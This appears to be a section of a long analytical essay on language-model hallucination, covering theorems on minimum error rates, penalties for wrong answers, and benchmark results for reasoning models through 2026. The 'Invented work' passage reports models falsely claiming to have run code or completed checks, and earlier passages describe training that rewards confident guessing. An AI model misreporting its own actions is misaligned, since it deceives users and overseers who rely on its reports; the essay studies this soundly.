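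The comparison with people is more persuasive for long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that fixed targets such as 50% or 80% success aren't based on measured human performance, and that there is little reason to think people would succeed half the time on long tasks of any difficulty. *Improved visualizations of METR time horizons paper* warns against treating 99% as the human level, because people may succeed less than 80% of the time on some tasks. If so, an agent wouldn't need near-perfect reliability on month-long projects to match the people who do them now.

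### Earlier claims of a wall

People who expect steady improvement also point out that critics have announced limits before, and that models soon passed them.

In February 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves. One of their tests was Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks into a given arrangement. The best ordinary language model they tried solved about 63% of the puzzles. That September they tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and it solved 98%. On a version that disguised the puzzles with unrelated words, no ordinary model solved more than 5%, but o1-preview solved 53%.

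François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed a set of puzzles called ARC, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. In June 2024 he helped launch a prize for solving them, with an announcement that progress towards AGI had stalled. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5%. In December 2024 an early version of the company's o3 model scored 76% within the spending limit and 88% with far more computing power. Chollet accepted the result as a breakthrough.

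The critics still had a point, because both had doubted what language models could do on their own, and o1 and o3 also relied on reinforcement learning and long chains of thought. Kambhampati's group also found that o1-preview solved only about 24% of Blocksworld puzzles that needed at least 20 steps, so it still became less reliable as tasks got longer.

People remember these two cases because models got past the supposed limit. Optimists have made bad predictions too, as Karpathy's story about his perfect ride in a Waymo shows. The cases are good evidence that a low score today is a poor guide to next year's score. They are weaker evidence about reliability, because going from 5% to 88% on a puzzle set is a different achievement from going from 99% to 99.9% on a job.

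### The 2025 rise in hallucination and the slow gains in consistency

Some of the reasoning models OpenAI released in 2025 hallucinated more than their predecessors, which complicates the case that errors fall as models improve. Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing offers an explanation, since training that rewards right answers without penalizing wrong ones could easily produce a more capable model that also guesses more. OpenAI's later results fit this explanation, as gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini.

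The improvement came from the model declining to answer more often, not from it knowing more. Hallucination fell because OpenAI worked on it, so general progress in capability may not be enough to reduce it.

The slow gains in consistency are harder to explain. People who expect errors to fall can reply that Rabanser and colleagues' reliability score doesn't measure the failure rate. Only a third of its consistency component measures whether an agent gets the same result each time. The rest measures whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money, which many customers wouldn't care about.

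The measure of repeated results also treats constant failure as perfect consistency. An agent that succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task scores (2*p* − 1)², so an agent that always fails scores 1, and its score falls to 0 when it improves enough to succeed half the time. Some of the slow progress may come from models that have started to succeed occasionally at tasks they used to fail every time.

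That reply doesn't cover predictability, which the constant hazard model leaves out. An agent could improve from 90% to 99% success and still give its user no sign of which jobs had failed.

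## Whether mathematics sets a minimum hallucination rate

Error rates could fall for years without ever reaching zero. Since 2023, several groups of computer scientists have proved that language models must hallucinate, and journalists have cited their theorems as evidence that hallucination can't be prevented. Each theorem makes assumptions about how a model learns or what counts as a correct answer, so it applies to real products only if they meet those assumptions.

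### Facts that appear once in the training data

The theorem closest to everyday use comes from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It concerns what they call arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman called Alexa Wilkins eating a tuna sandwich last Tuesday. A model can know what she ate only if it has read about it. The theorem doesn't cover systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which follow from rules that a model can learn.

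The proof uses an idea of Alan Turing's that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The share of observations that are one of a kind is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 50 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

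The same holds for facts in text. If 20% of the facts in a model's training data appear exactly once, about 20% of the facts in fresh text of the same kind will be absent from that data. A model that predicts text well must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to statements that weren't in its training data. The false statements of this kind vastly outnumber the true ones, and the model can't distinguish between them, so nearly all of that 20% will be false when the model generates text.

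In symbols, with probability at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

where *M* is the share of facts that appear exactly once in *n* training documents, *F* is the number of true facts and *H* the number of plausible falsehoods. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in real text. If half of all posts about lunch appear once, a calibrated model will make up about half of the lunches it describes.

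The correction terms are usually small. With a million documents, 7/√*n* is 0.7%. But each person has only 364 possible wrong birthdays, so for that kind of fact 300*F*/*H* is about 82%. Subtracting that from an *M* of 20% gives a negative number, so the theorem sets no minimum hallucination rate in this case. A later version fixed this.

Kalai and Vempala assume ideal conditions: the training text contains no falsehoods, each document holds at most one fact, and the world doesn't change. Messier data would probably lead to more hallucination. Their assumption that the unseen statements are all about equally likely to be true matters more. A model that had learned that someone eats at the same café every day could guess where she had lunch, and Kalai and Vempala accept that such patterns would reduce hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) shows the importance of a related assumption, that unseen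 facts are on average equally probable. Without it, an error term grows with the number of training documents until the bound no longer sets a minimum.

The theorem also doesn't explain the most notorious hallucinations, references to articles that don't exist. A real article usually appears many times in the training data, because its authors and several indexes list it. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent such references, and suggest that the model may be too small to store them all. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of *The Shining*. A model can't work out from a rule that the novel came out in 1977, so it must learn the date through repetition, but the date of a famous novel is repeated often.

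More training data doesn't necessarily remove a minimum hallucination rate. In many collections, the share of items that appear only once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Minutes of public meetings, for example, are full of details that nobody repeats. If training data follows this pattern, a larger model trained on more text would know more facts, but roughly the same share of the facts in its training data would appear only once.

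Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, studied the relationship between these three quantities experimentally. They considered treating the bound as an exact equation but kept to the qualitative relationship because the coefficients varied a lot with the model and the data. They also note that miscalibration depends on the true distribution of facts, which people often can't observe outside an experiment. It is therefore hard to use the theorem to predict a commercial model's hallucination rate.

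### From judging statements to making them

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to errors of every kind, by comparing the task of writing a true statement with the task of recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and the other half are random falsehoods. A language model can take this test if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

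error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, is the gap between the probability that the model gives to all the statements it accepts and the probability that real text gives to them.

The proof starts with the falsehoods that the model accepts. Each has a probability above 1/*E*, so a model that accepts 10% of the falsehoods must produce falsehoods at least 10% of the time. If the model rejects 10% of the valid statements and *δ* is small, then about 10% of its output consists of statements it would reject. The valid statements among these each have a probability of 1/*E* or less, so together they make up only a small share of all its output, at most *V*/*E*. The rest of the 10% is false. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives the inequality, and the factor of two appears because valid statements and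 falsehoods each make up half of the test.

A model that misjudges 10% of the items must therefore write falsehoods about 20% of the time, less the corrections. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that now includes questions and the option of saying "I don't know". If *s* is the share of training examples whose question gets an actual answer exactly once, then with probability at least 99%

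error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *E* is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday, and *N* is the number of training examples. With *s* at 20%, 100 million examples and *δ* at zero, the floor is about 18%. They also describe an algorithm that reaches about 20%, so the bound is nearly as strong as it could be.

Some errors come from a poor model rather than missing facts, and their minimum rate changes with the model. A trigram model, the dominant kind in the 1980s, uses only the previous two words. It can't tell whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence has no such minimum. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered two or three. The model receives the word as the chunks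 D, EEP, SEE and K, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

### What further training changes

Both theorems subtract the model's miscalibration, *δ*. Pretraining keeps *δ* small, because a model that gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold could reduce its training loss by scaling those probabilities up or down. Developers then train the model further, often with reinforcement learning, to give answers that people prefer, and this stage doesn't require *δ* to stay small.

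A model that learned from text in which every question about a birthday gets a date, but now answers "I don't know" to all of them, makes no errors. Its *δ* is close to 1, so the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that answers what it can from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala had already written that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", and Kalai and colleagues conclude that it is inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 are consistent with this. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

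Calibration in the theorem refers to how often the model writes something compared with how often real text contains it, whereas the everyday sense refers to whether the model's stated confidence is accurate. A model that answers "I don't know" when asked about obscure birthdays is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense but may be very well calibrated in the everyday sense. A developer can therefore give up the kind of calibration that forces hallucination without making the model's stated confidence less accurate.

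A model that abstains still lacks the missing fact, however, so the minimum error rate becomes a minimum for errors and abstentions combined. People's knowledge is limited in the same way.

### A penalty that makes guessing unprofitable

Whether a model abstains depends largely on what its developers reward, and accuracy scoring rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, but "I don't know" might still score lower there than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

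They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's answer has probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *q*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *q*)*t*. The *qt* terms cancel, leaving *q* > *t*, so guessing is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

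With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or three points. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty as two, which is the figure for a threshold of two-thirds.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong marking | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −1.40 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, o4-mini's accuracy was two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would average −2.01 points per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.56. Both would score below a model that always said "I don't know", which would get zero, although neither was tested under that rule.

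Hallucination researchers have penalized wrong answers before. Kalai and colleagues would also state a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question, and would do this in the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. Whatever the value of *t*, the best policy is then to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds it. Testers can check whether a model follows this policy by varying *t* and seeing how its answers and errors change.

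A rule that a model should answer only above a confidence threshold doesn't help if the model's confidence is no lower for doubtful answers. A model with 90% confidence in every answer would answer every question at a threshold of 75%, despite the penalty for wrong answers. Search helps with missing facts, but Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing, and that search may not fix errors such as miscounting letters.

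### Breadth against validity

A model that often abstains avoids errors by leaving out some of what it could say. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study this tradeoff in a more abstract setting, where a learner sees one valid example after another and must then produce new ones. Let *K* be the set of valid outputs and *G* the set that the learner can produce. The learner avoids hallucination if *G* contains nothing outside *K*, and has full breadth if *G* contains all of *K*. For broad classes of possible *K*, no learner can guarantee both. Researchers call the failure to produce some valid outputs mode collapse.

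Suppose the examples so far are 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the rule is either "powers of two" or "multiples of four". A cautious learner continues with 64 and 128, which fit both rules, but it misses 12 and 20 if the rule is "multiples of four". A bolder learner says 12 and may be wrong. With only two candidate rules, the learner could stick to numbers that fit both until an example such as 12 ruled out "powers of two". The theorem concerns collections with so many candidate rules that no such strategy works for all of them.

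The result doesn't show how large the trade-off is for any real model. A legal assistant that cites only cases it is sure of will miss some relevant ones, but it could still be worth paying for. The setting also leaves out negative examples. If someone told the learner that 12 was invalid, it could rule out "multiples of four" at once. Developers provide this kind of feedback when they train a model on people's judgments of its answers.

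### Questions built to defeat every model

Other proofs rely on the limits of what any computer program can do, not on statistics. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that turns each prompt *s* into an answer. They assume that each prompt has exactly one correct answer, *f*(*s*), and count any other answer as a hallucination.

Their proof adapts the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in any set that a program could enumerate, *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, including every stage of their training. List all possible prompts too, *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. Now define the correct answers so that

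*f*(*s*ᵢ) ≠ *h*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ) for every *i*

Model 0 is then wrong on prompt 0, model 1 on prompt 1, and so on. To make each model wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues choose *f*(*s*ᵢ) to differ from the answers of models 0 through *i*. Model 5, for example, is wrong on prompt 5 and every later prompt.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that every model will hallucinate on some queries, regardless of its size, training or design. The paper notes that this conclusion requires that the correct answers can be ones that none of the listed models compute.

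But Xu and colleagues build *f* to contradict the models, and they don't show that the facts of medicine or law resemble it. They reply that their formal world is part of the real one. This shows that a given model fails on some task, but not that anyone needs that task done. The same argument applies to any program that always gives an answer, including banking software. Abstaining doesn't help in this setting either, because "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be the correct answer.

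*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives an example of a prompt that would cause such a failure. The prompt asks a model to write a grammatical sentence that it is incapable of writing. No output can satisfy this request, but a person asked to write a sentence that they are incapable of writing would fail too.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a slightly stronger version of the diagonal argument and show that it is compatible with a hallucination rate as close to zero as anyone likes. This is possible because users may very rarely send the prompts on which a model fails, even if there are infinitely many of them. Suppose people send prompt 1 half the time, prompt 2 a quarter of the time, prompt 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every prompt after the twentieth fails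 on infinitely many prompts, but users send one of them only about once in a million requests.

Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer in its training data and returns a blank for anything else. If the training answers are always acceptable and there is enough data, the chance of meeting a question outside that data becomes as small as required. The amount of data needed can be enormous, since 26 letters and a space allow about 4 × 10²⁸ possible prompts of 20 characters. They describe the program as a tool for the proof and don't insist that anyone use it. The proof is meant to show that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

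This result doesn't contradict Kalai and Vempala's, because the memoriser succeeds only when its data covers nearly everything people ask, and few facts would then appear just once. With less data, there are still facts that appear only once.

Suzuki and colleagues compare the remaining errors to those in data compression, where engineers accept a scheme that fails on a large set of messages if those messages almost never occur. They add that the comparison may not suit every field. It is weakest where someone is trying to cause a failure, because an attacker can deliberately send a rare prompt.

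### How much computing goes into each token

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, look for a limit in the amount of work a model does. To produce its next token from *N* tokens of text, a transformer (the design behind nearly all large language models) carries out a number of operations that grows as

*N*² × *d*

where *d* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The amount doesn't depend on how hard the question is. They ran a small Llama model on different prompts of 17 tokens, and it always used the same 109 billion or so operations. Their theorem is that if a prompt of length *N* contains a task that takes on the order of *n*³ steps or more, with *n* smaller than *N*, the model will unavoidably hallucinate. They cite a classic result in computer science, the time-hierarchy theorem, which guarantees that some problems need more steps than any given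 budget allows. They conclude that agents can't do such tasks or check another agent's work on them.

Some of their examples don't support the theorem. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the usual method takes about *n*³ steps, but writing both matrices in the prompt takes at least 2*n*² tokens, so *N*² alone is at least 4*n*⁴, which is more than *n*³. The formula also understates the work done on short prompts. For 17 tokens and a *d* of about 3,000, it gives under a million operations, roughly 100,000 times fewer than they measured. A model with enough operations may still not have learned to use them well, but the operation count alone doesn't prove that it must fail.

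The argument is sounder for a model that has to answer at once. People usually get the answer wrong when they multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. A single pass through a transformer is similarly limited, because it does a fixed amount of computation for a prompt of a given length. A chain of thought removes that limit. Each token the model writes requires another pass, so a chain of *T* tokens gives it at least *T* times the computation, and the length of the prompt doesn't fix *T*. DeepSeek-R1's success at counting letters is a small example.

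Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, though they call this an intuition that needs more rigorous analysis. They argue that each step still has the same limited power, and that models have far too few tokens for many complex tasks. The first argument is weak, because a computer's processor also does only a little at each step and can still carry out very long calculations. The token limit is a real constraint. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks, and writing them all out would overflow a context window of a million tokens.

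An agent with tools doesn't have to write out the moves, because a short program can list them in about a second. Sikka and Sikka use the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, as an example of a task that is hard to check. Comparing every route through 20 cities takes about 10¹⁷ comparisons, and they stipulate that the checker may use no shortcuts. A standard method finds the shortest route in about 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. Checking an answer can also take less computation than producing it. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test the product of two *n* × *n* matrices in about *n*² steps, with a small and controllable chance of error.

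Some problems remain too hard for any computer, such as breaking a strong cipher without the key. For these, Kalai and colleagues treat "I don't know" as a valid answer. Sikka and Sikka's limit applies only to a language model working alone. They accept that several models working together can do more than one, and they point to systems that combine models with more rigorous software.

### From theorems to timelines

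A theorem would be a reason to expect transformative AI later if it showed that the systems companies would use must hallucinate too often for the work they would do. None of these theorems shows this. The bounds on arbitrary facts are numerical but apply only to models before further training. The diagonal argument covers every model but doesn't establish how often models hallucinate. Sikka and Sikka's claim holds only for models without tools.

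The bound on arbitrary facts could still matter, because much office work depends on details that appear in only one place, such as the terms of a particular contract. A new employee doesn't know these details either, and looks them up. Kalai and Vempala suggest letting models consult a database of facts, even one made only from the training data, because a database keeps exact records that a model may lose. The difficulty is then whether an agent notices that it needs to look something up.

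Suppose that 2% of an agent's steps depend on a fact that it never learned but could find in a file. If it notices 95% of these gaps, they cause mistakes on 0.1% of steps, and by the compounding formula a 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time. If it notices only half of them, they cause mistakes on 1% of steps, and the job succeeds about 37% of the time. The share of missing facts is the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't use the theorem to predict which one to expect.

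Two measurements would help. One is the share of steps in real jobs that depend on a fact the agent has never seen and can't look up, since better training on the same data wouldn't fix those. The other is how often agents that can search and are allowed to abstain still guess at facts they could have looked up, measured across several generations of models. If that rate stopped falling while the models improved at everything else, a forecaster would have good reason to forecast a later date. If it kept falling, the minimum hallucination rate for base models wouldn't be holding back the products built on them.

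## Whether reasoning models hallucinate more

The theorems leave open whether hallucination in commercial models is rising or falling. In April 2025 it appeared to be rising. OpenAI had just released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. According to their system card (OpenAI, 2025), the safety document that developers publish with a new model, both hallucinated more than o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, on questions about people. The online analysis *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* recounts that some commentators took this as a sign that AI progress had stalled.

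### What OpenAI measured

PersonQA is a set of questions on publicly available facts about people. o1 answered 47% of them correctly and hallucinated on 16%. o3 answered 59% correctly but hallucinated on 33%, about twice o1's rate. o4-mini answered 36% correctly and hallucinated on 48%.

OpenAI wrote in the card that small models such as o4-mini have less knowledge of the world and tend to hallucinate more. It wrote that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces more true claims and more false ones. OpenAI added that it would need more research to understand the cause.

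The figures allow a rough test of the explanation for o3. For o1, the two rates add up to only 63%, and the card does not explain the other 37%. It describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but if both rates were shares of attempted answers, they would add up to 100%. They are most likely shares of all the questions, with abstentions making up the rest. OpenAI's later results for SimpleQA use the same categories.

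On that reading, o1 attempted 63% of the questions and got 25% of its attempts wrong. o3 attempted 92% and got 36% of those attempts wrong, and o4-mini attempted 84% and got 57% wrong. If o3 had made more claims than o1 but of the same quality, 25% of its attempts would still have been wrong.

Out of every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. The extra questions were probably harder, because a model that abstains tends to skip the questions where its confidence is lowest. If o1 had guessed on those 29 questions and got 12 right, it would have matched o3's results, so answering more often could explain all of o3's rise in hallucinations. It can't explain o4-mini's rise, because o4-mini attempted 21 more questions per 100 than o1 and still got 11 fewer right.

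Whether o3 was worse than o1 depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, o1 scores 31 points per 100 questions, o3 scores 26 and o4-mini scores −12. o3 scores higher than o1 only if the penalty is less than about 0.7 points.

The gap was much smaller on SimpleQA, where o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong, and o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong. o1 abstained on only about 9% of those questions, which left few for o3 to guess at instead. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, pointed out that OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA, as far as he could tell. He doubted that a rise from 16% to 33% on it deserved dozens of headlines. His doubt was reasonable, but *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* cites two outside tests with similar findings, including a leaderboard that asks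 models questions that the text provided doesn't answer.

### Rewards that favour guessing

The leading explanation, which Kalai and colleagues argue for, is that training rewards guessing. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this on small models in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained three Qwen models and one Llama model with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. A correct answer earned one point and anything else earned nothing. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know.

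The researchers then asked the models questions that nobody could answer, because a necessary fact was missing or the conditions made no sense. After training, all four models declined to answer less often on all three sets of these questions. One Qwen model declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

In one example, the original problem says that someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting at 1, and erases one of them. The task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The researchers removed the condition that the numbers start at 1, which leaves infinitely many solutions. The trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers, worked through the algebra and answered 37.

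The reward explains this behaviour well. Every training problem had an answer, so the models never earned a point for saying "I don't know" but sometimes earned one for making an unsupported assumption. The models were small, with at most eight billion weights, and the questions were impossible to answer rather than merely obscure, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can cause overconfidence but not how much of o3's rise in hallucinations it caused.

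### Longer thinking and smaller models

The evidence mostly goes against another suspicion, that long chains of thought cause hallucination because each step is another chance to go wrong. *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* observes that GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, had also begun to refuse less and hallucinate more, and concludes that the cause probably lies elsewhere in training. Reinforcement learning could still be a cause, because developers use it on ordinary chat models too. The paper also reports that o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, hallucinated about as often as o3 did. If long chains of thought caused false claims, o3-pro should have hallucinated more.

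Comparing a model with itself at different settings is a cleaner test, and AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, makes this possible. Its first version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partly correct and 28 as wrong. Models answer without search or other tools and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong. The benchmark's index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

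In August 2026 Artificial Analysis listed Claude Opus 5 with 60% of answers right and an index of 35 at its extra-high reasoning setting, and 61% right and an index of 37 at its maximum. The index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so 25% and 24% of answers were wrong. The higher setting made almost no difference, reducing wrong answers by about one percentage point. This comparison covers only the highest reasoning settings, but OpenAI's results suggest that reasoning also helps at lower ones. In September 2025 Kalai and colleagues reported that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, "especially when reasoning".

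o4-mini's small size explains more, because it can account for the model having less knowledge than o1. It must have had less, since it attempted more questions and got fewer right. But a model with little knowledge doesn't have to guess. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got only 16% of the AA-Omniscience questions right, but it gave wrong answers to just 26% of the rest. GPT-5 got 39% right and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest. The lowest rate in August 2026 was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion weights. A model that small has very little knowledge, so it must have declined to answer almost every question. Only o4-mini's training can therefore account for its attempting 99% of the SimpleQA questions.

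### Invented work

Some hallucinations are about the model's own actions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3 in April 2025 and reported that it often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation it claimed to have done a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT. These models lose access to their chain of thought from earlier turns, and Transluce suggested that this was one cause. When a user asks how the model reached an earlier answer, it can't look back at its reasoning, so it produces a plausible story.

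More knowledge of the world wouldn't fix this, because the missing fact is about the conversation. Rewards probably contribute too, since a grader who sees only the final report may score a false claim of success the same as a true one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests for this kind of falsehood. The first uses coding tasks to measure how often a model falsely reports completed actions, checks or tool access. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, did so four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The second asks a question that needs a web search when the search tool is unavailable. Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports and ran both tests without the instructions that normally discourage them, so the ratios are more informative than the rates. They suggest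 that training can reduce invented work, at least when the developer is looking for it.

### Teaching models to abstain

If rewards cause guessing, different rewards should reduce it. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a point for answering "I don't know" to those. The Qwen model whose refusal rate on unanswerable word problems had fallen to 8% now declined 85% of them. Although this training used only mathematics, the model also declined 99% of a set of impossible factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9%. Replacing only 1% of the problems made little difference.

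The same model's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on harder competition problems. Another Qwen model's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% when half of its training problems were unanswerable. Some of the loss may come from faulty data. The researchers had o3-mini rewrite problems to make them unanswerable, but when they checked a sample by hand, about 87% of the rewrites were unanswerable. Training on the rest would have penalised the model for solving problems that had solutions.

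This training teaches the model to recognise questions that have no answer, but it still rewards guessing when the model doesn't know an answer that exists, such as an obscure person's birthday. Let *u* be the chance that a question has no answer, and *q* the chance that the model would be right if it does have one. Answering scores (1 − *u*)*q* points on average, and declining scores *u*. If a question almost certainly has an answer, so that *u* is 1%, and the model has only a 5% chance of finding it, guessing scores about 0.05 points and declining scores 0.01.

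Training a model to refuse questions it would get wrong works better for some hallucinations than for others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that have no connection to anything the model knows from those that draw on real knowledge of the subject, such as naming the city where a physicist taught when asked where she was born. The researchers trained a Llama model to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unconnected hallucinations, while still answering 1,000 questions that it got right. It then refused 82% of new questions of the first kind, but only 28% of those where its wrong answer came from real associations. Training it directly on questions of the associated kind raised the refusal rate for them only to 33%. The researchers think this is because unconnected hallucinations look alike inside the model, while associated ones differ with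 each subject, so the model has no common pattern to learn.

OpenAI's small models suggest that abstention training can still prevent many errors. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave almost as many correct answers as o4-mini despite abstaining on about half of the questions. If the two models had about the same knowledge, about 96% of the answers the newer one withheld would have been wrong. But more than half of the answers it did give were also wrong. The model may be unable to distinguish many of these errors from knowledge, as the Llama experiment would predict, though nobody has checked.

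### The record from 2025 to late 2026

Starting in November 2025, Artificial Analysis ran the first version of AA-Omniscience on new models, so results on the same test can be compared across several generations. In October 2026 the company replaced it with a version that drops questions most models had learned to answer.

The table combines these results with OpenAI's, and most of the figures for wrong answers are calculated. For AA-Omniscience, they are the percentage of right answers minus the index, except for GPT-5, where they are the published hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions it didn't get right. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which gives its index as 13 and puts its accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's 39%. The figures for GPT-6 Astra are limits because it wasn't among the three most accurate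 entries that Artificial Analysis listed in September 2026, the lowest of which had an accuracy of 65%. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Wrong share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
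| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| AA-Omniscience v1 | GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 56% |
| AA-Omniscience v1 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| AA-Omniscience v1 | GPT-6 Astra | at most 65% | at most 21% | at least 14% | at most 24% |
| AA-Omniscience v1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 46% |
| AA-Omniscience v1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 26% |
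| AA-Omniscience v1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 40% | 7% | 43% |
| AA-Omniscience v1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 29% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Differences of a few points mean little. In its April 2025 system card, OpenAI reported that o4-mini answered 20% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 79% incorrectly. Its September figures for the same model, shown in the table, are four points better.

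The share of wrong answers fell at all three companies, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 made fewer errors than GPT-5 because it could answer more questions correctly (57%, up from 39%). It was slightly more prone to guessing, giving wrong answers to 86% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 81% for GPT-5. OpenAI's Astra also guessed less, bringing that share down to at most 60%.

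Google's errors fell mainly because its models declined to answer more often. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, right answers rose by about two points while wrong answers fell by about 18. Gemini 4 Carbon continued this trend on the revised test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives it an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly.

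The choice of measure affects how Anthropic's models compare. Claude Fable 5.1 answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.1 Opus and gave somewhat fewer wrong answers. But it rarely abstained, so its hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis calculates as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, was 73%, compared with 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Judged by that rate alone, Claude became much worse, even though a user asking both models the same questions would get fewer false answers from the newer one.

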